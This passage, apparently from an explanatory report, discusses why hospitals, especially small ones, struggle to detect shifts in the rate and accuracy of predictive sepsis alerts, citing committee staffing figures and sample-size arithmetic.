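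Dantes and colleagues found that information technology staff sat on only 41% of sepsis committees, ranging from 28% at the smallest hospitals to 55% at the largest. So at many hospitals, the committee that hears complaints about sepsis alerts may not include anyone who can look up how many alerts there were. Michigan had a separate committee for clinical AI, whose chairman did research on prediction models, and probably few hospitals of any size were as well prepared.

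More staff would not entirely solve the problem for the smallest hospitals, because they have too few patients to measure a shift quickly. A hospital with 20 patients and an alert rate of 9% has about two alerts a day. If the rate rose to 20.5%, as it did across the 24 hospitals, it would have about four, which often happens by chance even at the lower rate. Checking accuracy would take far longer. A hospital that admitted 35 patients a week, with 18% of them flagged as at Michigan before the pandemic, would need about six months to collect the 150 flagged patients required to detect a halving of the PPV. About one in five hospitals with a predictive sepsis alert had 25 beds or fewer. Realistically, those hospitals could learn of a shift like the one in 2020 only from their nurses, their vendor or another hospital.
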